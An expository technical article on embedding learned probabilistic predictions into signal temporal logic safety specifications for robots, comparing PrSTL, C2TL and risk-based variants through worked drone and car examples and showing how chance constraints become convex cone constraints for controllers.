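# Using learned probabilistic predictions inside temporal-logic safety specifications for robots

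## Why would a safety rule need to contain a prediction?

A temporal-logic specification is a formal statement of what a robot must do and must avoid over a period of time. It is precise enough for a computer to check a trajectory (the robot's positions and speeds, moment by moment) against it and return true or false. Engineers write these specifications for drones, cars and underwater vehicles, and the rules often concern distances, speeds and deadlines. But a robot can often only estimate the quantities in these rules, so since 2015 one line of research has written the estimate and its uncertainty into the rule itself.

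A drone inspecting a wall on a windy day might have to follow the rule "always keep more than one metre from the wall". A recording of the flight would show afterwards whether the drone obeyed, but the controller has to apply the rule before the drone moves, and the distance one second from now depends on a gust that has not arrived. A car turning across oncoming traffic faces a harder problem. Its distance from an approaching car at the crossing point depends on whether the other driver means to yield, and no sensor measures that. The driver's intention is a latent quantity, which means that it matters for safety but the robot cannot observe it directly.

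Wind and other road users also motivate Sadigh and Kapoor's *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2016). They argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a controller that lacks a model of the uncertainty around it. They want the predictor to supply a probability distribution over possible winds, rather than a single best guess such as 3 metres per second. A single guess would make the rule checkable again, but it will sometimes be wrong, and a rule built on one number can't account for how wrong it might be.

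### Writing the rule down

Most of this work starts from a formal language called signal temporal logic (STL). STL came from circuit testing, where engineers simulate a chip and check the resulting signals against a specification, as Maler and Ničković describe in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. Its smallest part is the predicate, an inequality μ(x) > 0 on the state x that is true or false at a given moment. If d is the drone's distance to the wall in metres, the wall rule uses the predicate d − 1 > 0.

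Larger formulas come from joining predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and from three temporal operators, each with a time interval that counts from the moment of evaluation:

- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ holds up to that moment.

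With r for the distance to a landing pad, here is a complete task for the drone:

G[0,20] (d − 1 > 0) ∧ F[0,20] (0.5 − r > 0)

The drone must stay more than one metre from the wall for the next twenty seconds and come within half a metre of the pad at some moment in that time. The rule for the turning car needs the operator "until", written U. If v is the car's speed in metres per second and g is the length in seconds of the next gap in traffic, (2 − v > 0) U[0,8] (g − 6 > 0) means that the car stays below 2 metres per second until a gap of more than six seconds opens, which must happen within eight seconds. If no such gap opens in time, the car has broken the rule, even if it waited safely. The time intervals are part of the specification, so a carelessly chosen one can cause a robot that behaves safely to violate it.

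Temporal operators can also be nested, as in one of Maler and Ničković's circuit rules. After a trigger, a signal's magnitude must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for 300, which is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). Checking this rule can require 900 time units of signal, the sum of the nested upper limits. For a robot, the same sum determines how far ahead predictions must extend.

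True or false is a coarse verdict, so STL also has a number, the robustness, for how far a trajectory is from the boundary between the two. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard recipe. The robustness of a predicate is the value of μ itself. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger; "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over its interval and "eventually" the maximum. Here is the drone's task on a trajectory of three points:

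| Time | Distance to wall, d | d − 1 | Distance to pad, r | 0.5 − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 m | 1.5 | 3.0 m | −2.5 |
| 10 s | 1.4 m | 0.4 | 1.2 m | −0.7 |
| 20 s | 1.8 m | 0.8 | 0.3 m | 0.2 |

The "always" part scores 0.4, the value at its worst moment, and the "eventually" part scores 0.2, the value at its best moment. The whole formula takes the smaller score, 0.2, so the trajectory satisfies it with 20 centimetres to spare. If the drone had passed the wall at 0.9 metres at the ten-second mark, the score would have been −0.1, however much clearance it had at the other two points.

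For "until", each moment at which the second condition might come true gives a candidate value, which is the smaller of the second condition's value at that moment and the first condition's lowest value up to then. The robustness is the largest candidate. For "stay clear of the wall until near the pad", the candidates in the table are −2.5, −0.7 and 0.2, so the robustness is again 0.2.

Robustness measures distance from a violation, but not how likely a violation is. A drone 0.4 metres from a wall has a robustness of 0.4 in both still air and a gale, even though the same margin is riskier in a gale. To distinguish these cases, the controller needs to know how far the wind is likely to push the drone.

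### What data can and cannot settle

Suppose a steady wind of unknown speed w blows towards the wall, with gusts on top. Before take-off, the drone's model treats w as Gaussian (a bell curve), with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. Each wind sensor reading equals w plus a gust, and the gusts are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule combines the starting distribution with the readings to give the posterior, which is the distribution over w given the readings so far. After n readings its variance is 1/(1/4 + n), so its standard deviation drops from 2 to 0.49 after four readings and 0.25 after sixteen.

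However, the steady wind and the next gust together push the drone. The predictive distribution describes this combined push by averaging the model's forecast over the possible steady winds, weighted by their posterior probability. In this example, its variance is the posterior variance plus 1, the variance of a gust. Its standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 1.11 after four readings and to 1.03 after sixteen, but never below 1, however long the sensor runs.

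More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (Sasfi, Padoan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two when predicting a system's behaviour directly from recorded trajectories. The covariance of the prediction captures the noise, and a separate bound covers the error from having only finitely many recordings. In a numerical case study, a controller that guarded against both was more cautious than existing schemes. The division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the equipment. If a laser measured the air upwind of the drone, the model could learn to predict some of the gust that would otherwise be treated as noise.

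### Turning a probability into a distance

A Gaussian gust has no maximum size, so no finite distance from the wall eliminates the risk of a violation, and someone has to choose an acceptable risk. A chance constraint expresses this choice by requiring a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, such as P(d > 1) ≥ 0.95. The required probability is 1 − ε, where ε is the violation probability allowed for one predicate at one time, here 0.05. The violation probability allowed for an entire run, Δ, is a separate quantity because a violation could occur at many different times during a long flight.

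Roboticists used chance constraints well before anyone combined them with learned predictors and temporal logic. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) planned a vehicle's path so that the probability of hitting an obstacle or leaving a permitted region stayed below a threshold. Earlier planners had assumed that every disturbance lay inside a known set.

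If the predicted distance is Gaussian, the probability turns into an ordinary margin. Let d have mean m and standard deviation σ, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. Then:

1. P(d > 1) = Φ((m − 1)/σ).
2. This is at least 0.95 exactly when (m − 1)/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(0.95).
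3. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the constraint becomes m ≥ 1 + 1.645σ.

The rule is now a deterministic inequality on a predicted mean, with a margin of 1.645 standard deviations added to the original metre. The multiplier is 1.645 because only drifting towards the wall breaks the rule; the better-known 1.96 is for an interval that leaves out both tails. The derivation in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) shows that the conversion is exact for a single linear constraint with Gaussian disturbances.

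The calculation becomes an approximation when a learned model describes more complicated motion. The controller in *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Approximation* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a learned model that predicts a mean and a variance. The controller treats the state as Gaussian, approximates the motion as linear around the predicted mean, and applies the same quantile to the resulting standard deviation.

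Back at the wall, suppose each metre per second of wind shifts the drone by 0.3 metres over the next second. The wind sensor's readings then translate into room to fly:

| Wind readings so far | Standard deviation of next push | Standard deviation of distance | Mean distance the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 m/s | 0.67 m | 2.10 m |
| 4 | 1.11 m/s | 0.33 m | 1.55 m |
| 16 | 1.03 m/s | 0.31 m | 1.51 m |
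| unlimited | 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.49 m |

The first four readings reduce the drone's required margin by more than half a metre. The next twelve reduce it by only four centimetres, because nearly all the remaining spread comes from gusts. In the bottom row, increasing the confidence level from 0.95 to 0.999 raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.09 and adds only about 43 centimetres to the margin. That figure is correct only if the far tail of the bell curve matches the real wind, which is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

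Sadigh and Kapoor simulated a case in which uncertainty about another car's speed changed the robot's behavior. A car wants to turn right at a red light while another car approaches. When the standard deviation of the other car's speed was zero, the controller turned first. When it was 0.4, with ε set to 0.2, the controller let the other car pass before turning. This one scenario, run under two settings, shows how uncertainty can affect the controller's decision, but it doesn't provide a collision rate. An ε of 0.2 is also lenient for driving, since it allows a one-in-five chance of violation at each moment.

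The simulated car and the drone both use receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The controller measures the current state, computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, and carries out only the first action before measuring and planning again. The short plans together may not make the best possible long plan, but the method tends to do well in practice, and the repeated measuring makes it more tolerant of disturbances and model errors. When a rule contains a prediction, each new plan can also use the latest posterior, so the drone in the table need not keep its distance of 2.10 metres once the readings come in.

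### Where the uncertainty sits

So far the only unknown has been the wind, which affects the drone's motion. The drone's next state depends on its current state, the control input and an uncontrolled disturbance such as wind. Tumova and colleagues also count ocean currents and slippery surfaces as disturbances. Engineers either give the disturbance a probability distribution or assume a bound on it and prepare for the worst case within that bound.

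A drone's own position may also be uncertain because its sensors are noisy. The drone therefore uses a belief, a probability distribution over its own state, which a filter updates with every measurement. Blackmore and colleagues' path planner handled this uncertainty, along with disturbances and modelling errors, by planning how the distribution of the vehicle's state would change over time.

Suppose now that the drone has perfect control and its position is known exactly, but a camera and a learned classifier estimate where the wall is. The predicate becomes p − α − 1 > 0, where p is the drone's known position and α is the wall's uncertain position, measured along the same line. The drone is no longer random, and the uncertainty is in the rule itself, through α.

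At a single moment, the source of an error doesn't affect how the margin is calculated. If independent Gaussian errors have standard deviations of 0.30 metres from gusts, 0.20 from localisation and 0.25 from the wall's position, their variances add up to a combined standard deviation of 0.44 metres, and the margin is 0.72 metres. Over time, the errors behave differently. A new gust comes every second and may cancel the last one, but if the wall is half a metre closer than the classifier estimated, that error lasts for the whole flight. A better look at the wall reduces the error in its position but has no effect on the gusts.

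*Safe Control under Uncertainty*, a 2015 preprint by Sadigh and Kapoor, argues that earlier work neglected uncertainty in the rule. Existing temporal logics, including STL, required exact parameters and bounds, which Sadigh and Kapoor considered unrealistic for a robot in an uncertain environment. In the basic form of Raman and colleagues' control problem, for example, the controller observes the full state and knows the environment's inputs in advance. Robust control did allow for uncertainty, but only as a worst-case disturbance to the dynamics, which can make a robot very cautious. Chance-constrained methods had shown promise in urban driving, but according to the preprint, most of that work also modelled uncertainty as part of the dynamics, with no intuitive link between the property the robot must satisfy and what its sensors and classifiers could establish. A disturbance term is an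 odd way to represent a classifier's 80 per cent confidence that a patch of air is free, because that uncertainty does not physically move the drone.

A safety rule doesn't strictly need to contain the prediction, because an engineer can always add the wall's position to the robot's state variables and treat it as uncertain. Sadigh and Kapoor do something close to this in a simulated flight with an uncertain battery, where the logarithm of the battery level becomes a thirteenth state variable and the rule adds a random error to it. But putting the prediction in the rule makes it easier to use a learned model. The classifier's posterior becomes the distribution of the rule's random parameter, α, and nobody has to invent equations of motion for a wall. Sadigh and Kapoor's logic, PrSTL, uses learned predictions in this way, as does C2TL, a closely related logic from the same period.

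## How does a predictive distribution become part of a formula?

In PrSTL, the distribution enters a formula through its predicates. Sadigh and Kapoor take an inequality that contains a random parameter α, compute the probability that the inequality holds, and compare this probability with a threshold. The result is true or false, so "and", "always" and "until" work as they do in STL.

They write the inequality as λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0, where ξ(t) is the robot's state and control input at time t. The sign is the opposite of STL's, so the wall rule p − α − 1 > 0 turns into α + 1 − p < 0. The probabilistic predicate is true at time t when

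P(λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε

The probability on the left is an average over α. If f(α) is the probability density of α, the condition reads

∫ I[λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0] f(α) dα > 1 − ε

where I[·] equals 1 if the inequality inside the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Each value of α gives an ordinary STL predicate, and the integral adds up the probability of all the values for which that predicate is true.

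Suppose a drone must stay more than a metre from a wall, and ε is 0.05, so the predicate's probability threshold is 0.95. The drone's classifier estimates that the wall is at position 0, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.25 metres. At 1.5 metres, the drone is far enough away if the wall is below 0.5, which is two standard deviations above the estimate. The probability of this is 0.977, so the predicate is true. At 1.4 metres the probability falls to 0.945 and the predicate is false. A true predicate in PrSTL means only that the inequality is probable enough under the model, not that the drone is actually more than a metre from the wall. Two drones at the same spot with different classifiers can therefore get different answers.

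The density f(α) is the predictor's current distribution for the time in question. For a fixed wall, it is the posterior over the wall's position, and for the next gust, it is the predictive distribution. Both α and ε can differ between predicates and change over time, so a designer could allow a 0.001 probability of hitting a person and a 0.1 probability of missing a landing pad.

The temporal operators then act on these true-or-false values. If the probability that the drone has enough clearance is 0.99, 0.96 and 0.93 at three successive moments, "always" is false because the third probability is below the threshold, and "eventually" is true because the first two pass it. The operators don't use the probabilities themselves, so a predicate that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one that is almost certain.

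This loses information when a formula contains "or". For example, a drone hovering diagonally off the corner of a box is clear of the box if it is beyond the front face or beyond the side face. If each condition holds with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, the drone is clear with probability 0.99. But the PrSTL formula "beyond the front or beyond the side" is false, because neither condition reaches the required 0.95 by itself.

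Ordinary STL is the special case in which α has a point distribution, so it takes one value with certainty. The integral is then 1 if the inequality holds for that value and 0 if it doesn't, so for any ε above zero the result is the same as in STL. The definition also permits ε = 0, but no trajectory could then satisfy the predicate, because the strict inequality would require a probability greater than 1. Because STL is a special case, a specification can mix deterministic and probabilistic rules. In a simulated quadrotor flight from the 2015 preprint, Sadigh and Kapoor use a deterministic rule to limit the roll input to 0.3 at all times. They also require the quadrotor to stay, with probability above 0.95, in the region that a classifier marks as free. This second rule starts at time 0.1 instead of 0 so that the classifier has some sensor data first.

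### When neither a rule nor its negation holds

Negation in STL swaps true and false, but in PrSTL it reverses the inequality inside the probability, so the negated predicate is true when P(−λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε. If the original inequality holds with probability 0.7, the reversed one holds with probability 0.3. When ε is 0.05, both probabilities are below the 0.95 threshold, so the predicate and its negation are both false.

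More generally, let q be the probability that the inequality holds. The predicate is true if q is above 1 − ε, and its negation is true if q is below ε. Anywhere in between, neither is true. With ε at 0.05, this undecided range runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so a small ε means that strong evidence is needed to establish either the predicate or its negation. The law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation must be true, therefore does not hold in PrSTL.

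The 2016 paper keeps the law of noncontradiction, which says that a statement and its negation can't both be true, by limiting ε to at most 0.5. The threshold, 1 − ε, is then at least 0.5, and two probabilities that add up to 1 can't both exceed it. The preprint allowed any ε up to 1 and accepted that a formula and its negation could both hold. With ε at 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.2, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 both pass. An implementation based on the preprint needs the later limit to prevent this.

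Jha, Raman and colleagues, in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, give C2TL two separate negations. Sadigh is a co-author of this paper too, and the basic predicate is almost the same: a chance constraint Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − ε, where φ is built from linear inequalities with Gaussian coefficients. The negations are:

- Logical negation, written ¬, is true when the chance constraint fails: Pr(φ) < 1 − ε.
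- Probabilistic negation, written ∼, is true when the opposite of φ is likely enough: Pr(not φ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The choice between logical and probabilistic negation can decide whether a car stops. The rule "if the lane is blocked, stop" is equivalent to "the lane is not blocked, or the car stops". Suppose the lane is blocked with probability 0.7 and ε is 0.05. Under logical negation, "not blocked" is true because the probability of a blockage is below 0.95, so the car may drive on. Under probabilistic negation, "not blocked" requires a probability of at least 0.95 that the lane is clear. That probability is only 0.3, so the car must stop. It must also stop under PrSTL's negation.

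Jha and colleagues prove that probabilistic negation implies logical negation whenever ε is below 0.5. The proof takes three steps:

1. If ∼ holds, then Pr(not φ) ≥ 1 − ε, so Pr(φ) ≤ ε.
2. Since ε < 0.5, ε is smaller than 1 − ε.
3. Therefore Pr(φ) < 1 − ε, which is logical negation.

The converse fails, as the blocked lane shows. When ε is above 0.5, the implication reverses, and a chance constraint and its probabilistic negation can both be true. The theorem excludes ε = 0.5, while PrSTL includes it, because C2TL requires a probability of "at least" the threshold and PrSTL requires "more than" the threshold. If ε and Pr(φ) are both 0.5, φ and its opposite both meet C2TL's threshold. But "at least" also allows ε to be zero in C2TL, which recovers an ordinary deterministic rule.

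C2TL also handles the corner of the box better. It allows "and", "or" and "not" inside the probability, so a designer can write Pr(beyond the front or beyond the side) ≥ 0.95, which the drone's probability of 0.99 satisfies. Jha and colleagues specify obstacles this way, as shapes bounded by several uncertain planes. Their planner loses some of the benefit because it selects one plane per obstacle when it converts the rule into constraints that a solver can handle.

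### Is it right to leave time out of the probability?

Neither PrSTL nor C2TL puts "always", "eventually" or "until" inside a probability. Jha and colleagues give two reasons for this. Timing requirements, such as visiting places in a certain order, come from the mission and are usually certain. Perception gathers information about a particular instant, so its errors belong in the predicates, which also concern an instant. Keeping the temporal operators of STL also means that its planning methods largely carry over.

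The reasoning works for a wall because one value of α applies to the whole flight, so a drone that obeys the rule at its closest approach obeys it everywhere else. If the probability of obeying the rule at the closest approach is 0.977 under the current posterior, the probability of obeying it throughout the flight is also 0.977. In this case, checking each moment separately is as good as checking the whole flight at once.

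A forecast is harder to treat this way because the time of an event may itself be uncertain. Suppose a truck will cut across the robot's lane during exactly one of the next 25 seconds, and the model assigns each second a probability of 0.04. With ε at 0.05, the formula "eventually the truck cuts across" is false, because no single second reaches the required probability of 0.95. The formula "the truck always stays out of the lane" is true, because the truck has a 0.96 probability of staying out in each second. Both results are wrong, since the model assigns probability 1 to the truck cutting across at some point. An ε below 0.04 would correct the second result but not the first.

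Jha and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that noisy prediction models affect how the environment is expected to evolve, as well as the robot's picture of the present. In one of their simulated cases, which depends on such a model, a car passes a tractor-trailer that may switch into its lane at an uncertain time. The specification uses "until" to require that either the car stays behind and decelerates until the trailer has switched, or the trailer keeps to its lane until the car is ahead and accelerating. The allowed violation probability was 0.015, and random simulations of the resulting controller gave an estimate of 0.0004. So the approach can produce a cautious plan even with a forecast, but the semantics don't guarantee one. The argument about perception justifies the design for maps and obstacles, but convenience is a better justification for using it with predictions of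 behaviour.

### Carrying probabilities through the temporal operators

Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, took another route. Their logic is also called PrSTL, but it differs from Sadigh and Kapoor's. The robot knows its own state exactly and holds a belief about the positions of hidden targets, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each camera observation. Instead of turning each predicate into true or false, Yoo and Belta keep the probabilities and combine them:

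- "Not" changes q to 1 − q.
- "And" multiplies two probabilities.
- "Always" multiplies the probabilities at all moments in the interval.
- "Eventually" multiplies the probabilities of failure at all those moments and subtracts the result from 1.

A separate operator, P, can compare the final number with a threshold. P can apply to a whole temporal formula, such as "eventually the robot finds the target", whereas Sadigh and Kapoor's threshold applies to a predicate at one moment.

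In Yoo and Belta's worked example, a predicate has probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 at times 0 to 3. The probability that it holds at least once is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.988. The same "eventually" formula would be false in Sadigh and Kapoor's logic with ε at 0.05, because the highest probability at any single time is 0.8, below the required 0.95. The combined probability is more useful for a search mission with many chances to find something.

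But the multiplication assumes independence. If fog hides the target now, it will probably still hide it a minute later, so four chances may make success only slightly more likely than one. In the extreme case, where success at any less likely moment always comes with success at the most likely one, the probability of at least one success is only 0.8. The rules can also give inaccurate probabilities for nested formulas, even when the separate moments are independent. The worked example also requires "eventually within three steps" at both time 0 and time 1. Yoo and Belta multiply 0.988 by 0.976 and get 0.964. But the two windows share three moments, and a calculation that accounts for this overlap gives 0.969.

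The error is larger for the truck. Multiplication gives a probability of 0.64 that the truck eventually cuts across, but the correct probability is 1. Even so, 0.64 is far more informative than "false". Yoo and Belta leave violations of their independence assumption to future work.

The logic was tested only in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft had 60 minutes to find a suspect called Tom, and then 30 minutes to find another called Jerry. The formula uses P to specify that the second search starts once the aircraft is certain it has found Tom. The controller chose the path with the highest estimated probability of success, so nobody had to set an acceptable risk for the mission. The aircraft found Tom at minute 29 and Jerry at minute 37.

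### Measuring how bad a violation is

All of these logics treat a one-centimetre violation the same as a one-metre violation. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) criticise chance constraints in general for this, because a loss beyond the threshold can grow without changing the probability of crossing it. They borrow an alternative from finance, the risk measure, which assigns a single number to a whole distribution of losses.

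For a safety rule, the loss L can be the amount by which the robot breaks the rule, with a negative value when there is room to spare. In PrSTL's notation, L is simply λ_α. Two risk measures are common:

- Value-at-Risk, VaR_ε(L), is the smallest number z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − ε. It marks where the worst ε share of outcomes begins.
- Conditional Value-at-Risk, CVaR_ε(L), is the average loss within that worst ε share. As a formula, it is the minimum over z of z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/ε, where E denotes the expected value.

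Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, build a version of STL on risk measures. They compute the risk of violating each predicate, take the larger risk for "and" and the smaller for "or", and require the result to stay below a bound. For a single predicate, requiring Value-at-Risk to be at most zero is equivalent to a chance constraint, because VaR_ε(L) ≤ 0 means the same as P(L ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out this equivalence for their own risk predicates.

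Conditional Value-at-Risk also accounts for the size of a violation. Suppose that a drone's path leaves half a metre to spare with probability 0.96, so L = −0.5, and comes too close to the wall with probability 0.04. With ε at 0.05, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consists of the 4 per cent that break the rule and another 1 per cent that obey it. If the violation is 0.1 metres, the average L over that 5 per cent is (0.04 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.5)/0.05 = −0.02.

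| Violation that occurs with probability 0.04 | Value-at-Risk | Conditional Value-at-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m too close | −0.5 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.9 m too close | −0.5 m | 0.62 m |

Value-at-Risk accepts both paths and gives them the same score, because the violation lies entirely beyond its cut-off. Conditional Value-at-Risk accepts the path that might intrude by 10 centimetres and rejects the one that might pass within 10 centimetres of the wall. (Lindemann and colleagues define the measure as the average of all losses greater than Value-at-Risk. For continuous distributions this is the same thing, but with two outcomes it would drop the 1 per cent of safe cases and reject both paths.)

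A limit on Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is always at least as strict as the matching chance constraint. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) explains that the average loss over the worst outcomes can't be lower than the smallest loss among them, so CVaR_ε(L) ≤ 0 implies P(L ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Safaoui and colleagues also object that the Value-at-Risk of a sum can exceed the sum of the individual Values-at-Risk. Suppose two independent faults each have a 0.04 probability of pushing the drone one metre towards the wall. At ε = 0.05, each fault alone has a Value-at-Risk of zero, so an engineer who budgeted for them separately would leave no margin. But the probability of at least one push is 0.078, so the Value-at-Risk of the total is one metre. Conditional Value-at-Risk is 0.8 metres for each fault and 1.03 metres for the total, so separate budgets, which add up to 1.6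 metres, would be enough.

How much this matters depends on the predictor and on the rule. For a Gaussian error, Conditional Value-at-Risk at 5 per cent only raises the multiplier on the standard deviation from 1.645 to 2.06, so the drone with the 0.25-metre classifier error would have to stay 1.52 metres from the estimated wall instead of 1.41. A chance constraint with ε at about 0.02 would have the same effect, so Conditional Value-at-Risk is useful mainly when the tail of the distribution isn't Gaussian. Majumdar and Pavone also consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions. If a drone is predicted to end up three metres inside a wall, the crash isn't thirty times as bad as if it were predicted to end up ten centimetres inside. Measuring the severity of a violation is useful when L reflects real harm, as it does when L is impact speed.

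Lindemann and colleagues combine both measures in one specification for a simulated robot. The robot must reach a region within five time units with probability at least 0.8, a requirement they express through Value-at-Risk. It must also keep the Conditional Value-at-Risk of hitting two obstacles at or below zero. Their logic also includes events outside the robot's control. If a person asks for help, the robot must reach a second region within three time units.

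Replacing probability with risk doesn't remove the difficulty with negation. The risk of breaking a rule and the risk of breaking its opposite can both be too high, so Safaoui and colleagues allow "not" only directly in front of a predicate. Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026) still take much the same approach in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*. They negate a predicate by reversing the signs in its inequality, keep the risk level below one half, and use a Value-at-Risk predicate that is equivalent to a chance constraint. In their simulations, the random quantity is the robot's own position, which the robot represents with a Gaussian belief.

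*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), also in the table, leaves STL unchanged and applies a risk measure once, to the robustness of the whole formula.

| Logic | What is random | Where the probability or risk sits | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | Nothing | Nowhere | Inequalities and time intervals |
| PrSTL of Sadigh and Kapoor | The parameter α in the rule | In each predicate at each time | A distribution for α and an ε for each predicate |
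| C2TL of Jha and colleagues | Coefficients of linear inequalities | Around a predicate or an "and", "or" and "not" combination of predicates | Gaussian means and covariances, and an ε for each chance constraint |
| Belief-based logic of Yoo and Belta | Positions of hidden targets | In predicates, then combined through the temporal operators | An initial belief, a model of target motion and a sensor model; a threshold only where P appears |
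| Risk-based STL of Safaoui and colleagues | The robot's state, because of disturbances | In each predicate, as a risk measure | A risk measure, its level and bound, and the mean and variance of the disturbances |
| Reactive risk logic of Lindemann and colleagues | Positions of regions and obstacles, and outside events | In each predicate about position, as a risk measure | A distribution for the positions, and a risk measure, level and bound for each predicate |
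| Belief-space risk STL of Han and colleagues | The robot's own state | In each risk predicate, as Value-at-Risk | Linear motion and sensor models with Gaussian noise, an initial belief and a risk level |
| STL with whole-formula risk, from Lindemann and colleagues | The entire trajectory | Around the robustness of the whole formula | Sample trajectories, a risk measure and its level |

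## How does a controller find a plan that satisfies such a formula?

Checking whether a finished trajectory satisfies a PrSTL formula is fairly easy, but a controller has to find one that does, which is harder. Sadigh and Kapoor treat this as an optimisation problem. The controller looks for the sequence of control inputs over the next H time steps that minimises an objective function while producing a trajectory that satisfies the formula. The objective might be the distance from a goal or the amount of tilting along the way.

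Finding a plan is difficult because every predicate contains an integral over α. For an arbitrary distribution, the controller would have to evaluate that integral numerically for each trajectory it considered. Sadigh and Kapoor avoid this by restricting the predicates to a form in which the integral becomes a simple inequality.

### From a Gaussian parameter to a cone

In this form, λ is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the weights are Gaussian:

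λ_α(x) = αᵀx, with α ~ N(μ, Σ)

The expression αᵀx is the sum of the state variables, each multiplied by its weight. The vector μ now holds the mean weights rather than standing for an STL predicate, and the matrix Σ holds the weights' variances and covariances. Sadigh and Kapoor consider the restriction mild because it covers Bayesian linear classifiers and because approximate inference can often replace another distribution with a Gaussian.

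A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. Here its mean is μᵀx and its variance is xᵀΣx, so its standard deviation is s = √(xᵀΣx). This is also the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)x, written ‖Σ^(1/2)x‖. The predicate then simplifies in six lines:

1. The predicate requires P(αᵀx < 0) > 1 − ε.
2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by s gives P(ν < −μᵀx/s) > 1 − ε, where ν is a standard Gaussian variable.
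3. By the definition of Φ, this is Φ(−μᵀx/s) > 1 − ε.
4. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), and the condition becomes Φ(μᵀx/s) < ε.
5. Φ is an increasing function, so μᵀx/s < Φ⁻¹(ε).
6. Multiplying by s gives μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε)‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ < 0.

The last line contains only known numbers and the state x, with no probability or integral. For ε = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −1.645, which gives the same margin of 1.645 standard deviations as before.

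An implementation should start from the last line of the paper's derivation because the intermediate lines contain an error. In those lines, both the 2016 paper and Sadigh and Kapoor's preprint divide by the variance, xᵀΣx, instead of its square root. With a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, this error would shrink the margin from 41 centimetres to 10.

Another problem with the form αᵀx is that the boundary between safe and unsafe always passes through the origin, because αᵀx is zero when every state variable is zero, whatever the weights are. Most walls don't pass through the origin. The usual remedy is to add a coordinate to x that always equals 1, so that its weight shifts the boundary. For a drone at position p and a wall at uncertain position a, the rule a + 1 − p < 0 uses x = (p, 1) and α = (−1, a + 1). If a has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, line 6 becomes 1 − p + 0.41 < 0, so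 the drone must stay at least 1.41 metres out, as in the earlier calculation. The classifier rule in *Fast Safe Mission Plans for Autonomous Vehicles* (Dey, Sadigh and Kapoor) includes the constant coordinate. The ceiling rule in the 2016 paper, as printed, has only the three position coordinates, so its boundary runs through the drone's starting point.

In the wall example, the standard deviation is the same wherever the drone is. It usually varies with position. Suppose the drone also has only a rough idea of the wall's angle, so that the wall's position is a + bs at a distance s along it, where the slope b has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, independent of a. The standard deviation of the wall's position is then √(0.0625 + 0.01s²), and the drone must keep farther away the farther along it flies:

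| Distance along the wall | Standard deviation of wall position | Required distance from the estimated wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.25 m | 1.41 m |
| 5 m | 0.56 m | 1.92 m |
| 10 m | 1.03 m | 2.70 m |

The edge of the allowed region is therefore a curve that bends away from the wall. This curve is a slice through a cone, and line 6 is a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of one vector to stay below a linear expression.

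### Which formulas stay convex

Cone constraints are useful because the region they allow is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the function the controller minimizes is also convex, any plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall, and solvers can find it efficiently.

The allowed region is convex only for ε up to 0.5. In that range −Φ⁻¹(ε) is zero or positive, so the constraint adds a non-negative multiple of a length, which is a convex function, to a linear term. At exactly 0.5 the multiplier is zero and the uncertainty no longer affects the constraint. For a larger ε the multiplier is negative, so the drone could fly closer to the wall where its estimate of the wall was less certain. The upper limit of 0.5 in the 2016 paper, which prevents a rule and its negation from both being true, therefore also keeps the optimisation tractable.

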